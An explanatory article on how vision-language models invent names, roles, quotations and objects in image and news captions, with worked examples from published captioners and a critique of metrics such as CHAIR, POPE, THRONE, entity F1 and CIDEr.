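# Invented names and false evidence in AI-written captions and news stories based on images

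## What counts as an invented fact in text written from an image?

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text. The best known are general-purpose assistants that describe any picture a user uploads, but researchers have also built specialised models for journalism that write captions for news photographs or whole articles based on them. All of these models sometimes state as fact something that neither the image nor the supplied text supports, which researchers call hallucination. For example, a model may describe a kettle that is not in a picture of a kitchen. When a model invents a name or a quotation in a news caption, it gives readers false information about a person.

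A neural network called an image encoder first turns the photograph into vectors, which are lists of numbers summarising each part of it. *Transform and Tell* (Tran, Mathews and Xie, 2020) divides the picture into a seven-by-seven grid and computes 2,048 numbers for each patch. *Knowledge Completes the Vision* (You, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the now common design, which adds a projector to convert the vectors into the form in which a language model represents words. The language model then estimates how likely each token in its vocabulary (a word or a piece of one) is to come next, given the image vectors, any supplied text and the words so far. It picks one, appends it and repeats. Rare names are built from several tokens, such as "arsh" in Varshini, an example from *Transform and Tell*. A model can therefore spell a real name that no training caption contained, but it can also spell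 a name that nobody has, and readers cannot tell the two apart from the text alone.

### Three tasks

How much of the text a picture can support depends on the task. The simplest task is to describe what is visible. Much of the research on this task uses COCO, a collection of everyday photographs captioned by crowd workers. *Visual News* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives a typical COCO caption, about a bunch of people holding red umbrellas. The caption is accurate, and anyone can check it against the picture, but it leaves out who the people are and why they have gathered.

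In news image captioning, a model receives a photograph and its article and writes a caption with names, places and events. *Good News, Everyone! Context driven entity-aware captioning for news images* (Biten, Gomez and colleagues, 2019) compares two captions for a photograph of the conductor JoAnn Falletta leading the Buffalo Philharmonic. A descriptive captioner produced "A group of people standing around a table." The paper's own system, which could draw on the article, named both Falletta and the orchestra. Named entities, meaning particular people, organisations, places, dates or works referred to by name, make up about a fifth of the words in the news captions collected for the paper. COCO captions exclude them by design. The drawback of the richer caption is that much of it is "not visually discernible", as *Beyond Vision* (Nguyen, Dao and colleagues, 2025) puts it.

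The third task is to write the article itself from only a photograph and some metadata, such as a headline or a date. The New York Times articles that Tran and colleagues collected average more than 950 words. A photograph and a few metadata fields don't contain enough information for that much specific reporting, so a model that writes at that length has to stay vague or make things up.

Most of the evidence on news captions comes from three datasets. GoodNews, from Biten and colleagues, pairs about 466,000 New York Times images from 2010 to 2018 with their captions and articles. NYTimes800k, from Tran and colleagues, has about 793,000 images from 14 years of the same newspaper, with more complete article text, and records where each image appeared in its article. Visual News, from Liu and colleagues, has more than a million images from The Guardian, the BBC, USA Today and The Washington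 Post.

In all three, researchers score the model's caption against the journalist's own, called the reference caption. The reference caption is not always a fair target, because journalists know things they never put in the article, and the article may be incomplete. Tran et al. found that many GoodNews articles lack their first few paragraphs, which often contain information a caption writer needs. You et al. point to a theatre photograph whose reference caption names the actress Ruth Wilson, although the article never mentions her. A model that wrote "Ruth Wilson" there would match the reference caption but have no basis for the name in the text it was given.

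### Where support can come from

A statement about a photograph can draw on the image, the supplied text, or knowledge from the model's training. The image can show that a man is standing at a microphone, and an article can establish that the hearing took place on a Tuesday. Knowledge from training can establish that Mark Zuckerberg is Facebook's chief executive, but not that he is the man at the microphone.

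Naming a person from their face requires two sources of information. The pixels show what the face looks like, but something else must link it to a name: a badge in the shot, a line in the article, a labelled portrait, or the model's memory of portraits from training. If the model correctly recalls the name from training, the image can fairly be said to support it, much as an image supports the word "giraffe" only for someone who has learned what giraffes look like. Any reader can check whether an animal is a giraffe, but a reader who doesn't know the face can't tell whether the model recognized it or made a lucky guess.

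Whether a statement is true and whether its source supports it are therefore separate questions. In a text-only example, under the definition in *FaithBench* (2024), if a passage states that water has a smell, a summary that says "water is odorless" is a hallucination, even though it is true. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) separates factuality hallucinations, which conflict with what is known about the world, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the input.

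The same thing happens with pictures. One photograph that You and colleagues reprint shows Zuckerberg before a Senate hearing. The 2020 captioning model from *Transform and Tell* wrote for it that Senator Jeff Flake of Arizona had said on Tuesday that he would not seek re-election. Flake did announce this on a Tuesday in October 2017, but the photograph does not support the claim.

In news, a true statement can still be a fault if the source doesn't support it. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, found that much of what summarizers add to their source text is true, and argued that it can give readers useful background. That seems right for an encyclopedia-style summary, but news has a stricter rule. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) tested chatbots on a reporting task with text documents.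 In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, they note that journalism requires an explicit source for every claim, while language models write with the same authority whether or not they have one. An editor who cannot trace a detail has to treat it as unsupported, even if it happens to be true.

These disagreements stem from choices that definitions of hallucination often leave unstated. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) lists them: what counts as the truth, how much of it the model can access, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. The last choice matters most for a news caption. If the article is mainly about one man and the photograph shows another, the caption has to follow the photograph on who is pictured. Models do not reliably keep to that order of precedence. *Mandela-Bench* (2026) tests cases where prior knowledge of a famous image outweighs what is visible in an altered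 copy.

A detail counts as invented only if the text also asserts it. Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, give the example of "a bench for people to sit on", which mentions people without placing any in the scene. They also set aside objects that appear only as depictions (a painting of a ship), objects that the caption says are absent, and objects that it says may be present. Such mentions made up 1.3% of all object mentions in captions from LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, and between 4.2% and 5.0% in captions from four newer ones. Hsu and colleagues studied objects, but the distinction also applies to people. In "a man who may be Mark Zuckerberg", the reader can see that the name is a guess.

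### Kinds of invention

The clearest case is an object that the text mentions but the image doesn't show. *Defining and Quantifying Visual Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (Rawte, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) includes a caption that places a person outside a building, but a reader can see at a glance that the picture has no building.

An invented name is one given to someone or something in the image without support, whether or not anyone of that name exists. Given a still of Meryl Streep and Clint Eastwood in *The Bridges of Madison County*, a 2023 captioning model by Kalarani and colleagues named the woman "Francesca Kincaid". The story's lovers are Francesca Johnson and Robert Kincaid, so the model had combined her first name with his surname, producing a name that no character in the book has.

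Giving the wrong person a name that does belong to the story is a narrower fault, worth treating separately. An article in NYTimes800k is about Erica Takato, a Japanese woman who had wanted to work with small children, but its photograph shows a male nursery teacher holding out a bug to his class. Three of the model versions that Tran and colleagues compared, including one with no access to the image, captioned it as a picture of Ms. Takato. In a subtler case, the reference caption for a fashion photograph reads, from left, Jacquemus, Salvatore Ferragamo and Stella McCartney. MERGE, the captioner of You and colleagues, gave all three names but swapped the first two. Its developers present the result among their examples of correct grounding.

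In a wrong-role error, the caption identifies the person correctly but misstates their job, relationship or part in the event, such as by calling a witness a suspect. Captions can also get the place or date wrong. Rawte and colleagues show a model placing a stretch of the Newfoundland coast in Brittany. In an example from You and colleagues, two captioners dated a 2011 Toyota Tacoma to 2005.

False evidence is a specific detail, such as a quotation, a number or an event, that is presented as fact but that nothing in the image or the supplied text supports. One of the Takato captions quoted her as saying that she was "so frustrated" and had "lost hope of being able to work". This quotation is false evidence unless the article contains those words, in which case the model only attached them to the wrong picture. Readers can't tell which from the caption alone, and the quotation marks make it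 more convincing.

These six kinds overlap only partly with the eight that Rawte and colleagues drew up. Four student interns labelled 2,000 captions that three models had written for photographs from The New York Times's Twitter account, and then settled on the errors that kept recurring. The team graded the categories by severity:

| Severity | Category | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming | Contextual guessing | Content unrelated to the picture |
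| Alarming | Identity incongruity | Wrong identity for a person |
| Alarming | Geographic erratum | Wrong place or landmark |
| Mild | Visual illusion | A misleading feature distorts the description |
| Mild | Gender anomaly | Wrong gender |
| Mild | VLM as classifier | Failure to tell several things apart |
| Low | Wrong reading | Misread lettering in the image |
| Low | Numeric discrepancy | Wrong count |

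Identity incongruity is formally defined as a failure to tell a person's "real and fake identity traits" apart. This definition is hard to apply, but the example is clearer. Kosmos-2, a small model from 2023, captioned a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as Sean Parker on one run and as Google co-founder Sergey Brin on the next. The two different wrong names suggest that the model had no stable link between the face and any name.

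The interns agreed well with one another, but the scheme fits news poorly. It has no category for a wrong role or a wrong date, and an invented quotation would have to go under contextual guessing, with the missing building. It also allows only one label per sentence, though a single news caption can contain several kinds of error. Another scheme, *ZINA* (2025), has a type called "Fact" for wrong people, places and countries. But it defines every hallucination as a departure from the image's visual content, which alone seldom shows what country a street is in.

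### One caption, phrase by phrase

One of the GoodNews examples reprinted by You and colleagues is a photograph of Moxie Marlinspike. The newspaper's caption identifies him as the founder of Open Whisper Systems, a maker of the encryption app Signal. Kalarani's captioner generated "Mark Zuckerberg chief executive of Facebook." The *Transform and Tell* captioner generated the same name and title and added that Facebook "has been accused of using the Signal app". The case study prints the captions without the article, so one column below cannot be fully completed.

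| Phrase | Photograph | Article | Knowledge of the world | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mark Zuckerberg" | Shows another man | May mention him, but cannot put him in the picture | He exists | Right name on the wrong person if the article mentions him, otherwise invented name |
| "chief executive of Facebook" | No support | No support for the man shown | True of Zuckerberg, false of Marlinspike | Wrong role |
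| "accused of using" Signal | A portrait cannot show an accusation | Open | A business link existed | False evidence, unless the article reports it |
| "the Signal app" | No support | Very likely mentions it | Signal exists | None, as a bare name |

"Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Facebook" gives the correct job title, so a fact-checker who looked only at the words would pass it, but it is false as a caption for a picture of someone else. The accusation is worse because it says something damaging about a company and could remain in the text even if an editor corrected the name. The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, did describe Open Whisper Systems as a maker of encryption technology for Facebook, Google and WhatsApp, but this connects Facebook to the firm only as a user of its technology and is not evidence that anyone made an accusation.

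In the case study, a note marks "Signal" as missing from the shorter caption. The longer caption contains the word and has no such note, so it does better on a count of names even though it makes an unsupported accusation. MERGE identified Marlinspike correctly but called him "a co-founder" of the company, where the newspaper has "founder". Unless the article supports the change, this is a small error about his role, and a score based on names cannot reflect the error because neither word is a named entity.

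## How are invented objects, names and claims counted?

To count invented details, researchers need to know what claims a text contains and what is true of the picture. This is fairly easy for everyday objects in the COCO dataset, because annotators have marked which of 80 kinds of object appear in each photograph. News photographs have no such record, so researchers compare the names in a generated caption with those in the journalist's caption, which makes scores for names much harder to interpret than scores for objects.

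### Matching words to a list of objects

The standard object metric is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced. A program splits a caption into words, turns plurals into singulars and uses a list of synonyms to map the words to COCO's 80 objects, so that "player" becomes "person". It handles compounds separately, so a hot dog does not count as a dog. An object counts as present if the annotators marked it or if one of COCO's human-written captions mentions it. CHAIR needs both sources because the annotators marked only dining tables, for instance, while people writing captions also mention coffee tables. Any other object in the caption counts as hallucinated. CHAIR has a version per object and a version per sentence:

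CHAIRi = hallucinated objects ÷ all objects mentioned

CHAIRs = sentences with at least one hallucinated object ÷ all sentences

Suppose a photograph shows a woman reading a book on a couch, with a dog beside her, and three models caption it:

| Made-up caption | Objects mentioned | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| "A woman sits on a couch with a dog." | 3 | 0 |
| "A woman reads a book on a couch beside a cat." | 4 | 1 (cat) |
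| "A dog lies next to a laptop and a cup." | 3 | 2 (laptop, cup) |

Three of the ten objects are hallucinated, so CHAIRi is 30%. Two of the three sentences contain a hallucinated object, so CHAIRs is 67%. The second and third captions count equally in the per-sentence score, although the third has twice as many errors. On one standard COCO test set, Rohrbach and colleagues found hallucinated objects in 7.4% to 17.7% of captions, depending on the model.

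A model can lower its CHAIR score by naming fewer objects. If the third caption were "An indoor scene", CHAIRi would fall to one in seven, or 14%. CHAIR also depends on the prompt. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) gave five models two prompts with nearly the same meaning. When they asked for a "short caption", 32.7% of the captions from LLaVA, an early open model, contained a hallucinated object. When they asked for a "brief description", LLaVA's captions grew about 40% longer and the figure rose to 62.7%. Part of the increase occurs because a longer caption has more chances to contain at least one error, but the per-object score also rose, from 10.5% to 18.8%. The change of prompt reversed the order of LLaVA and another model, MultiModal-GPT, on that score.

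CHAIR does not measure errors in names. The caption that called Moxie Marlinspike "Mark Zuckerberg" would count, at most, as mentioning a person, and because the picture does show a person, CHAIR would count no error.

### Asking the model yes-or-no questions

Li and colleagues proposed skipping the caption and questioning the model directly. Their test, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), uses 500 COCO photographs with six questions each, all of the form "Is there a car in the image?" Half the questions are about objects in the picture and half are about absent ones. The researchers chose the absent objects at random, from the most common objects in the dataset, or from the objects that most often appear alongside those in the picture. Accuracy fell as the absent objects became more plausible. InstructBLIP, the best of the five models, answered 88.7% of questions correctly when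 the absent objects were random, 81.4% when they were common and 74.4% when they were objects that often appear with those in the picture.

The answers are easy to score, but POPE's main score, F1, can mislead. It combines precision, here the share of "yes" answers that are correct, with recall, the share of present objects to which the model answers "yes":

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

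A model that answers "yes" to every question has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of 66.7%. MultiModal-GPT got exactly this score on the questions about common objects. LLaVA's F1 stayed between 66.7% and 68.7% across four wordings of the question, which Li and colleagues present as evidence that POPE is more stable than CHAIR. But LLaVA had answered "yes" to more than 95% of the questions in the main test, so its F1 could not vary much.

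POPE is also a poor guide to what a model will write when it describes a picture freely. Li and colleagues did find that two models' answers were consistent with their captions. None of the 1,303 objects that InstructBLIP marked as absent appeared in its captions, and only five of MiniGPT-4's 1,445 did. But when Kaul, Li and colleagues (2024), in *THRONE*, ranked 11 models by POPE and by the hallucinations in their free descriptions, the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.2, where 1 would mean the same order. In one of their examples, LLaVA-1.5 described a man hanging clothes on the back of a car and didn't mention a traffic light. When asked whether there was a traffic light, it answered yes and placed the man near it.

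Six questions also leave most possible errors untested. When Kaul and colleagues asked about all 80 objects for every image, LLaVA-1.5's F1 fell from 86.1% to 69.7%. Part of this drop comes from the mix of questions, because most of the 80 objects are absent from any given photograph, so even a low rate of false "yes" answers produces many errors.

Researchers still use POPE. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports higher POPE accuracy as evidence of fewer hallucinations. Some of the models tested had been fine-tuned on about 160,000 yes-or-no questions like those in POPE. Accuracy also rose in models trained without those questions, but neither result shows that the models' captions improved.

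### Using a language model to read the caption

THRONE, the method of Kaul and colleagues, returns to free descriptions but replaces CHAIR's word matching with a language model. The model under test describes a photograph in detail. A separate language model then reads the description, without seeing the photograph, and answers whether the text implies that each of the 80 objects is in the image. If the answer is yes for an object the annotators did not mark, that object counts as hallucinated.

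Language models misread text too, and may answer differently when a question is reworded. Kaul and colleagues therefore used three sizes of FLAN-T5, a small open model, asked each question in three wordings, and kept a verdict only if all nine answers agreed. Using human judgments on a sample, they estimated that THRONE's verdicts of hallucination were correct 96% of the time, compared with 91% for CHAIR. For example, in one description of a fruit shop, the bananas made "an appealing presentation for customers". CHAIR counted a hallucinated person, while THRONE did not, because the phrase does not mean that any customers were in the shop.

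THRONE's main score also makes it harder to do well by saying little. It combines precision, the share of mentioned objects that are present, with recall, the share of present objects that the description mentions, but gives precision more weight:

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall ÷ (0.25 × precision + recall)

With a precision of 80% and a recall of 60%, F0.5 is 75% and the evenly weighted F1 is 69%. A caption such as "An indoor scene" has almost no recall, so it scores badly.

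The approach can extend beyond objects if the questions do. For *SC-Captioner* (2025), GPT-4o wrote five questions per image about relations and positions, human experts checked them, and language models answered them from the caption alone. This method can only catch errors that the questions cover, so a caption's false accusation against a company goes uncounted if no question covers accusations.

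### Mentions that are not claims

The fruit shop is an easy case, and THRONE does much worse on harder ones. The paper by Hsu and colleagues that distinguishes mentions from claims includes a dataset, NAME-Bench, of 25,497 object mentions from captions that five models wrote for COCO photographs. GPT-4o was given each caption without the image and labelled whether it asserted that the object was there. COCO's annotations showed whether the object was in the photograph. Together, these labels divide the mentions into true claims, false claims (the hallucinations) and non-assertive mentions, such as the people in "a bench for people to sit on".

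Hsu and colleagues measured how often each occurs naturally by taking captions for 2,000 random images per model. The share of false claims was 28.2% for LLaVA-1.5 and between 5.7% and 8.9% for the four newer models. They then built larger samples of non-assertive mentions and ran CHAIR and THRONE on them. They used a majority of THRONE's nine votes because its unanimity rule would have left most of these mentions unscored.

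| Model | False claims, % of object claims | Non-assertive mentions CHAIR counts as errors, % | Non-assertive mentions THRONE counts as errors, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 28.2 | 46 | 55 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.6 | 49 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 8.9 | 51 | 49 |
| InternVL3-8B | 7.0 | 54 | 52 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B | 5.7 | 46 | 48 |

CHAIR and THRONE both count as hallucinations about half of the non-assertive mentions, which name an object without claiming it is present. The share must be higher for absent objects, because neither metric counts an error when the object is in the picture. THRONE wrongly counts 0% to 14% of plain denials, such as "no cars are visible", compared with 30% to 68% for CHAIR. But THRONE does worse than CHAIR on depictions, such as a poster of a horse. Both metrics count half or more of the hedged mentions, such as "possibly a remote control".

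CHAIR counts some non-assertive mentions, which don't claim that an object is in the image, as errors, and this flaw matters more as models improve. In 1,000 object mentions by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, about 50 are non-assertive, and CHAIR counts some 25 of those as errors. The other 950 are claims, of which about 63 are false. CHAIR counts about 43 of these as errors and misses the rest, partly because it also counts as correct any object named in COCO's human captions. About 25 of the 68 errors it reports are therefore not false claims. Hsu and colleagues put the share of reported errors that are really non-assertive mentions at 28% to 37% for the four newer models. The share is about 2% for LLaVA-1.5, which makes so many false claims that non-assertive mentions barely affect its error count.

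Developers could thus improve a model's CHAIR score without making the model more accurate. If they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to drop all its non-assertive mentions, it would still make the same 63 false claims, but its score would fall from 6.8% (68 errors in 1,000 mentions) to 4.5% (43 in 950). Changing "possibly a remote control" to "a remote control" would remove a useful warning for the reader without changing the score, since CHAIR counts one error either way if the remote is absent.

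If hedged mentions are ignored, a model could put "possibly" before every object and be scored as making no false claims. Whether to count a hedge as a weak claim is a matter of convention. Hedges were also the category on which human annotators agreed least with GPT-4o. Two people relabelled 250 mentions and agreed with GPT-4o about 91% of the time on whether a mention was a claim. Where they agreed that a mention was not a claim, they matched GPT-4o's category for 99% of denials but only 83% of hedges.

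Hsu and colleagues also tested twelve hallucination detectors, which estimate how likely each mention is to be invented, mostly from signals inside the captioning model. When set to flag 10% of true claims, the detectors flagged 14% to 80% of non-assertive mentions as hallucinations, depending on the detector and the model. One detector, SVAR, measures how much attention the model pays to the image as it writes a word. It flagged at least 97% of denials, which is expected because a model writing that there are no cars has no car in the image to attend to.

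Some hallucination detectors mostly measured where a word appeared in the caption. Hallucinations tend to come late, and on LLaVA-1.5 position alone ranked a hallucinated mention above a true one 81% of the time. When Hsu and colleagues compared only mentions at similar positions, the PAS detector did no better than chance on any of the five models.

Retraining the detectors helped, but less on newer models. With about 100 non-assertive examples in their training data, the detectors flagged only 4% to 6% of non-assertive mentions from LLaVA-1.5. They needed five to ten times as many of these examples to reach 5% to 10% on the newer models, and they then caught fewer real hallucinations. The newer models seem to word non-assertive mentions and real hallucinations similarly. Even a detector that read only the text could often tell when a hedged object was absent from the image.

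NAME-Bench covers only COCO's 80 objects and five fairly small open models. COCO's annotators missed some objects, so a few of the "false" claims are probably true. Hsu and colleagues discarded about 45% of the mentions that GPT-4o first labelled non-assertive, because they were compounds such as "teddy bear" or fit none of the four categories.

### Claims that no list covers

Human readers can mark any kind of false statement, including those that a fixed list of objects would not cover. Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, had three people mark the exact words that were wrong in each of 20,000 texts about images, in four languages. Five models wrote most of the texts, and people wrote the other 1,600 with deliberate mistakes. The annotators labelled each error as an invention, a wrong description of something real, a misreading of visible text,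 a miscount or something else. They did not mark expressions of uncertainty such as "it looks like", because Mickus and colleagues consider them desirable.

Annotators also had to mark any factual claim that the image could not verify. This rule is reasonable for descriptions of pictures, but it would not work for news. Under this rule, annotators checking the journalist's caption for the Marlinspike photograph would have to mark the pictured man's name (unless they recognised him), his company and its product as hallucinations.

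Automatic judges that look at the image have the same problem. *VELA* (2025), which introduces a metric for long captions, lists captions with named entities among the metric's failures, because the image alone often does not show whether a name is right.

### Entity precision and recall

In news image captioning, researchers usually check names against the reference caption instead. Entity precision is the share of generated named entities that also appear there, and entity recall is the share of the reference caption's named entities that the model generated:

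Entity precision = matching entities ÷ entities generated

Entity recall = matching entities ÷ entities in the reference caption

F1 combines precision and recall with the formula used for POPE. Tran and colleagues used spaCy, a free language-processing program, to find the entities in the generated and reference captions, and counted a match only if the two strings were identical.

The reference caption for the Marlinspike photograph contains three entities: Moxie Marlinspike, Open Whisper Systems and Signal. Counted by hand, the three generated captions score as follows:

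| Captioner | Entities generated | Matching | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and colleagues | Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook, Signal | 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Kalarani and colleagues | Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MERGE, from You and colleagues | Moxie Marlinspike, Open Whisper Systems, Signal | 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

MERGE rightly scores highest. But the first caption's score comes entirely from the word "Signal", which it uses in an unsupported accusation. *ICECAP* (2021), which describes another news captioner, calls entity F1 "only an optimistic metric" because it ignores the context of a name. For example, MERGE swapped two designers in its caption for the fashion photograph, attaching their names to the wrong pictures. Precision and recall are still both 100%, because all three names in the caption match the reference caption.

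The more serious flaw is that a true name counts as an error if the journalist left it out. The reference caption for the photograph of Zuckerberg at the Senate names him, Facebook, Tuesday and the "Senate Commerce and Judiciary committees". MERGE's caption has the same facts but puts Judiciary before Commerce. If spaCy treats the committees as one entity, the strings differ, and precision is 75% even though the caption is correct. If MERGE had added that the hearing took place on Capitol Hill, where the Senate meets, precision would have dropped to 60%.

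Looser string matching solves part of this problem. *A Benchmarking Methodology to Assess Open-Source Video Large Language Models* (2026), which scores captions for news videos, accepts names that are similar enough, so "Boric" can match "Gabriel Boric". This gives fair credit for surnames, but a surname alone could also refer to a relative. A correct name still gets no credit if the reference caption omits it. Object scores based on reference captions have the same weakness. According to *SC-Captioner*, an earlier metric could fail to match objects that were in the image but missing from the human caption.

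Entity precision therefore does not measure how often a model invents names. MERGE's precision on GoodNews is about 33%, so about 67% of its names did not match the reference caption. Some of these were probably invented, others were true details that the journalist did not use, and others differed from the reference only in form. Some of the matching names may also have been lucky guesses or given to the wrong person. Measuring invention directly would require checking each name against the photograph, the article and whatever else the model received.

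### Why word overlap misses wrong names

Most papers on news captions also report BLEU-4 and CIDEr, which compare all the words of a caption with the reference caption. BLEU-4 calculates the shares of the generated caption's single words and two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the reference, then takes the geometric mean of the four shares. It lowers the score of captions that are too short and gives names no more weight than other words.

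Suppose a model copied the newspaper's caption about Marlinspike word for word but replaced his name with "Mark Zuckerberg". Twelve of its 14 words would match, as would 11 of 13 word pairs, 10 of 12 triples and 9 of 11 runs of four. Its BLEU-4 score would be 84 out of 100, although it names the wrong man. MERGE's caption names the right man but uses different wording. It matches on 10 words, four pairs, two triples and one run of four, for a score of 24. Researchers normally compute BLEU over a whole test set, using the same arithmetic.

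CIDEr is better suited to names. It gives each word or run of words a weight that rises with its rarity in the dataset, so "Marlinspike" counts for far more than "founder". For this reason, both Tran and colleagues and *ICECAP* describe it as the most suitable of the usual caption scores for news. But CIDEr still measures only whether the rare words match, so an invented name lowers the score in the same way as a true name that is missing from the reference caption. A wrong name can even lower the score less if it is famous, because names that appear in many captions have lower weights.

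Rohrbach and colleagues showed on the COCO dataset that caption scores such as CIDEr are a poor measure of invention. For a photograph of a woman on a cell phone, one model's caption said she was sitting on a bench that was not there. That caption had a CIDEr score of 0.87, while a correct one scored 0.54. Across the captions of three models, the correlation between CIDEr and the absence of hallucinated objects was between 0.19 and 0.26. Training a model to raise its CIDEr score could also make it invent more. After such training, one captioner's score rose from 107.6 to 117.2, but the share of its captions with a hallucinated object also rose, from 8.4% to 13.6%.

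Despite these weaknesses, overlap scores are sometimes all that researchers have. Chen, Plum and colleagues (2026) built *MUNIChus*, the first multilingual news captioning benchmark, from BBC articles in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Sinhala and Urdu. The paper gives a figure of more than 700,000 images, but the counts in its dataset table add up to about 154,000. Chen and colleagues left out entity scores because these require a program that finds names reliably, and such programs are scarce and perform poorly for Sinhala and Urdu. Any name the program misses is left out of the score, whether it is right or wrong. They also ruled out BERTScore and BLEURT, two newer metrics that go beyond word overlap, because neither supports those two languages.

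The remaining metrics were BLEU-4 and CIDEr. The model with the highest average CIDEr score, a fine-tuned version of Aya-vision-8b, scored 78.3 in English and 100.1 in Hindi but only 10.2 in Sinhala. The Sinhala captions may contain many wrong names, or they may have the right names but be worded differently from the BBC's. It is impossible to tell which from the published scores.

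## Why do models describe things that are not in the picture?

A false detail in a caption can have several causes. The image encoder may miss or confuse something in the photograph. The language model may write what usually appears in such a scene, regardless of what the encoder supplied, and the image may influence each new word less as the text grows. Training captions that mention things no photograph shows may also have taught the model to add such details. Any of these causes can produce the same false word, so to tell the causes apart, researchers look for patterns in the errors or examine the model's internal workings.

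### Misreading the image

An encoder reduces a photograph to a limited set of numbers, and small or ambiguous details can get lost. TopDown, a captioner that Rohrbach and colleagues tested in 2018, wrote that a cat was lying on the ground with a frisbee. The photograph showed a frisbee and a black and white animal that was not a cat. Another caption from that period read "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", although the picture had no fork. Forks go with plates of food, so the model could have produced the word from the earlier words alone.

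To separate these two kinds of mistake, Rohrbach and colleagues built two extra models. One saw only the image and estimated the probability that each COCO object was in it. The other saw no image and ranked the possible next words given the words so far. They then scored the captioners' errors against both:

Image consistency = probability of the word given only the image

Language consistency = 1 ÷ rank of the word in the language model's list

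The language model ranked "fork" first, ahead of "spoon" and "bowl", so the word's language consistency was 1. The image model's top predictions were a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table. The fork therefore seems to have come from the wording of the sentence rather than from the picture.

Rohrbach and colleagues then removed parts of TopDown one at a time. The full version hallucinated objects in 10.8% of captions. Without its attention mechanism, which weights regions of the image differently for each word, it did so in 14.2%. The rate rose to 25.7% when the model also lost the separate features for each region and received only a summary of the whole picture. The versions that hallucinated least tended to make errors like the image model's, while those that hallucinated most tended to make errors like the language model's. One captioner's errors also shifted during training, from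 resembling the language model's to resembling the image model's.

These results suggest that when a weak encoder extracts little usable information from the picture, the model falls back on strong language habits and predicts the usual words. The evidence comes from a few versions of one captioner, built on a type of neural network no longer used for this task. The two scores also leave the cause unclear when both models predict the same wrong word.

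### When the expected word wins

A model's language prior is its prediction of the next word from the text alone, regardless of the image. Its influence is easy to see in the 2018 captions. Furniture made up 20% to 50% of the hallucinated objects, depending on the captioner, and the dining table was the most common hallucinated object for nearly every captioner. Hallucinated tables often followed the word "sitting" or "top", and hallucinated sinks often followed "kitchen". Objects that were in the picture had a similar effect. When a picture contained a cat, for example, the caption was more likely to mention a laptop that wasn't there.

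Rohrbach and colleagues also tested captioning models on pairs of objects that had never appeared together in the training captions. The share of captions with a hallucinated object rose from 8.4% to 11.3% for TopDown and from 15.4% to 21.3% for a simpler model. One hallucinated word could also lead to others. When they compared TopDown with a version that could not name absent objects, the rest of the sentence after a hallucinated word differed 47.3% of the time.

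Encoders have improved much since then, but the prior can still override the image. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) showed ten open models 493 pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana. The models had 7 to 72 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Depending on the model, the colour in the picture scored higher than the object's usual colour in 58% to 96% of cases.

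Information about the banana's blue colour reached the language model even when the model answered "yellow", and the expected word overrode it later. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues compared each model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, for the blue banana and for a yellow one. In eight of the ten models, the average difference was the same size to within 10% whether the model went on to answer "blue" or "yellow". A simple classifier could also identify the colour from the early layers about equally well in both cases.

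Some of the other evidence in the paper is less informative. The gap between the final scores for "blue" and "yellow" predicted success well, but this is almost true by definition because those scores determine the answer. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also replaced the activations with those from an ordinary yellow banana, which changed 60% to 84% of answers from the image's colour to the usual one. This confirms that the activations carry the colour, but doesn't explain why a model sometimes ignores it. The colour of a large object is also easy to encode, whereas the lettering on a badge or a face in a crowd may never reach the language model.

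Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, studied the same conflict with ordinary photographs. They gave models a picture and a caption with one word missing, such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach." The words suggest volleyball, but in the photograph the women are playing soccer and the men are playing volleyball. The study used 2,839 such items and five open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. It measured the strength of the prior from the probabilities a model gave without the image:

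Prior strength = P(text-only guess) ÷ [P(text-only guess) + P(correct word)]

If the text alone makes "volleyball" nine times as likely as "soccer", the prior strength is 0.9. All five models gave more wrong answers when the prior was stronger, even after Fang and colleagues controlled for how much of the relevant visual content the caption already described.

They also asked yes-or-no questions to find out where the models went wrong. All the cases they compared began with a wrong guess from the text alone. In some, the model kept its guess after receiving the image, and in others it corrected the guess. The scores below are averages over the four models for which the paper gives this comparison:

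| Example question | Right answer | Score when the model kept its wrong guess | Score when it corrected the guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is soccer being played in the image? | Yes | 82% | 92% |
| Are the women playing soccer? | Yes | 84% | 94% |
| Are the women playing volleyball? | No | 24% | 58% |

The largest gap, 33.7 percentage points, is in rejecting a false combination of things that are both in the picture. This weakness is worrying for news captions, because a photograph of a hearing may contain both a senator and a witness. A habit of answering "yes", like LLaVA's on POPE, could also explain the low scores in the third row, but it explains less of the difference between the two columns.

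Models sometimes answered every question correctly and still filled in the wrong word. They did this more often when the prior was at least 0.99, but accuracy was only 1.8 to 7.8 points lower. The model with the largest drop made ten errors in 99 cases when the prior was that high, compared with one in 43 when it was lower.

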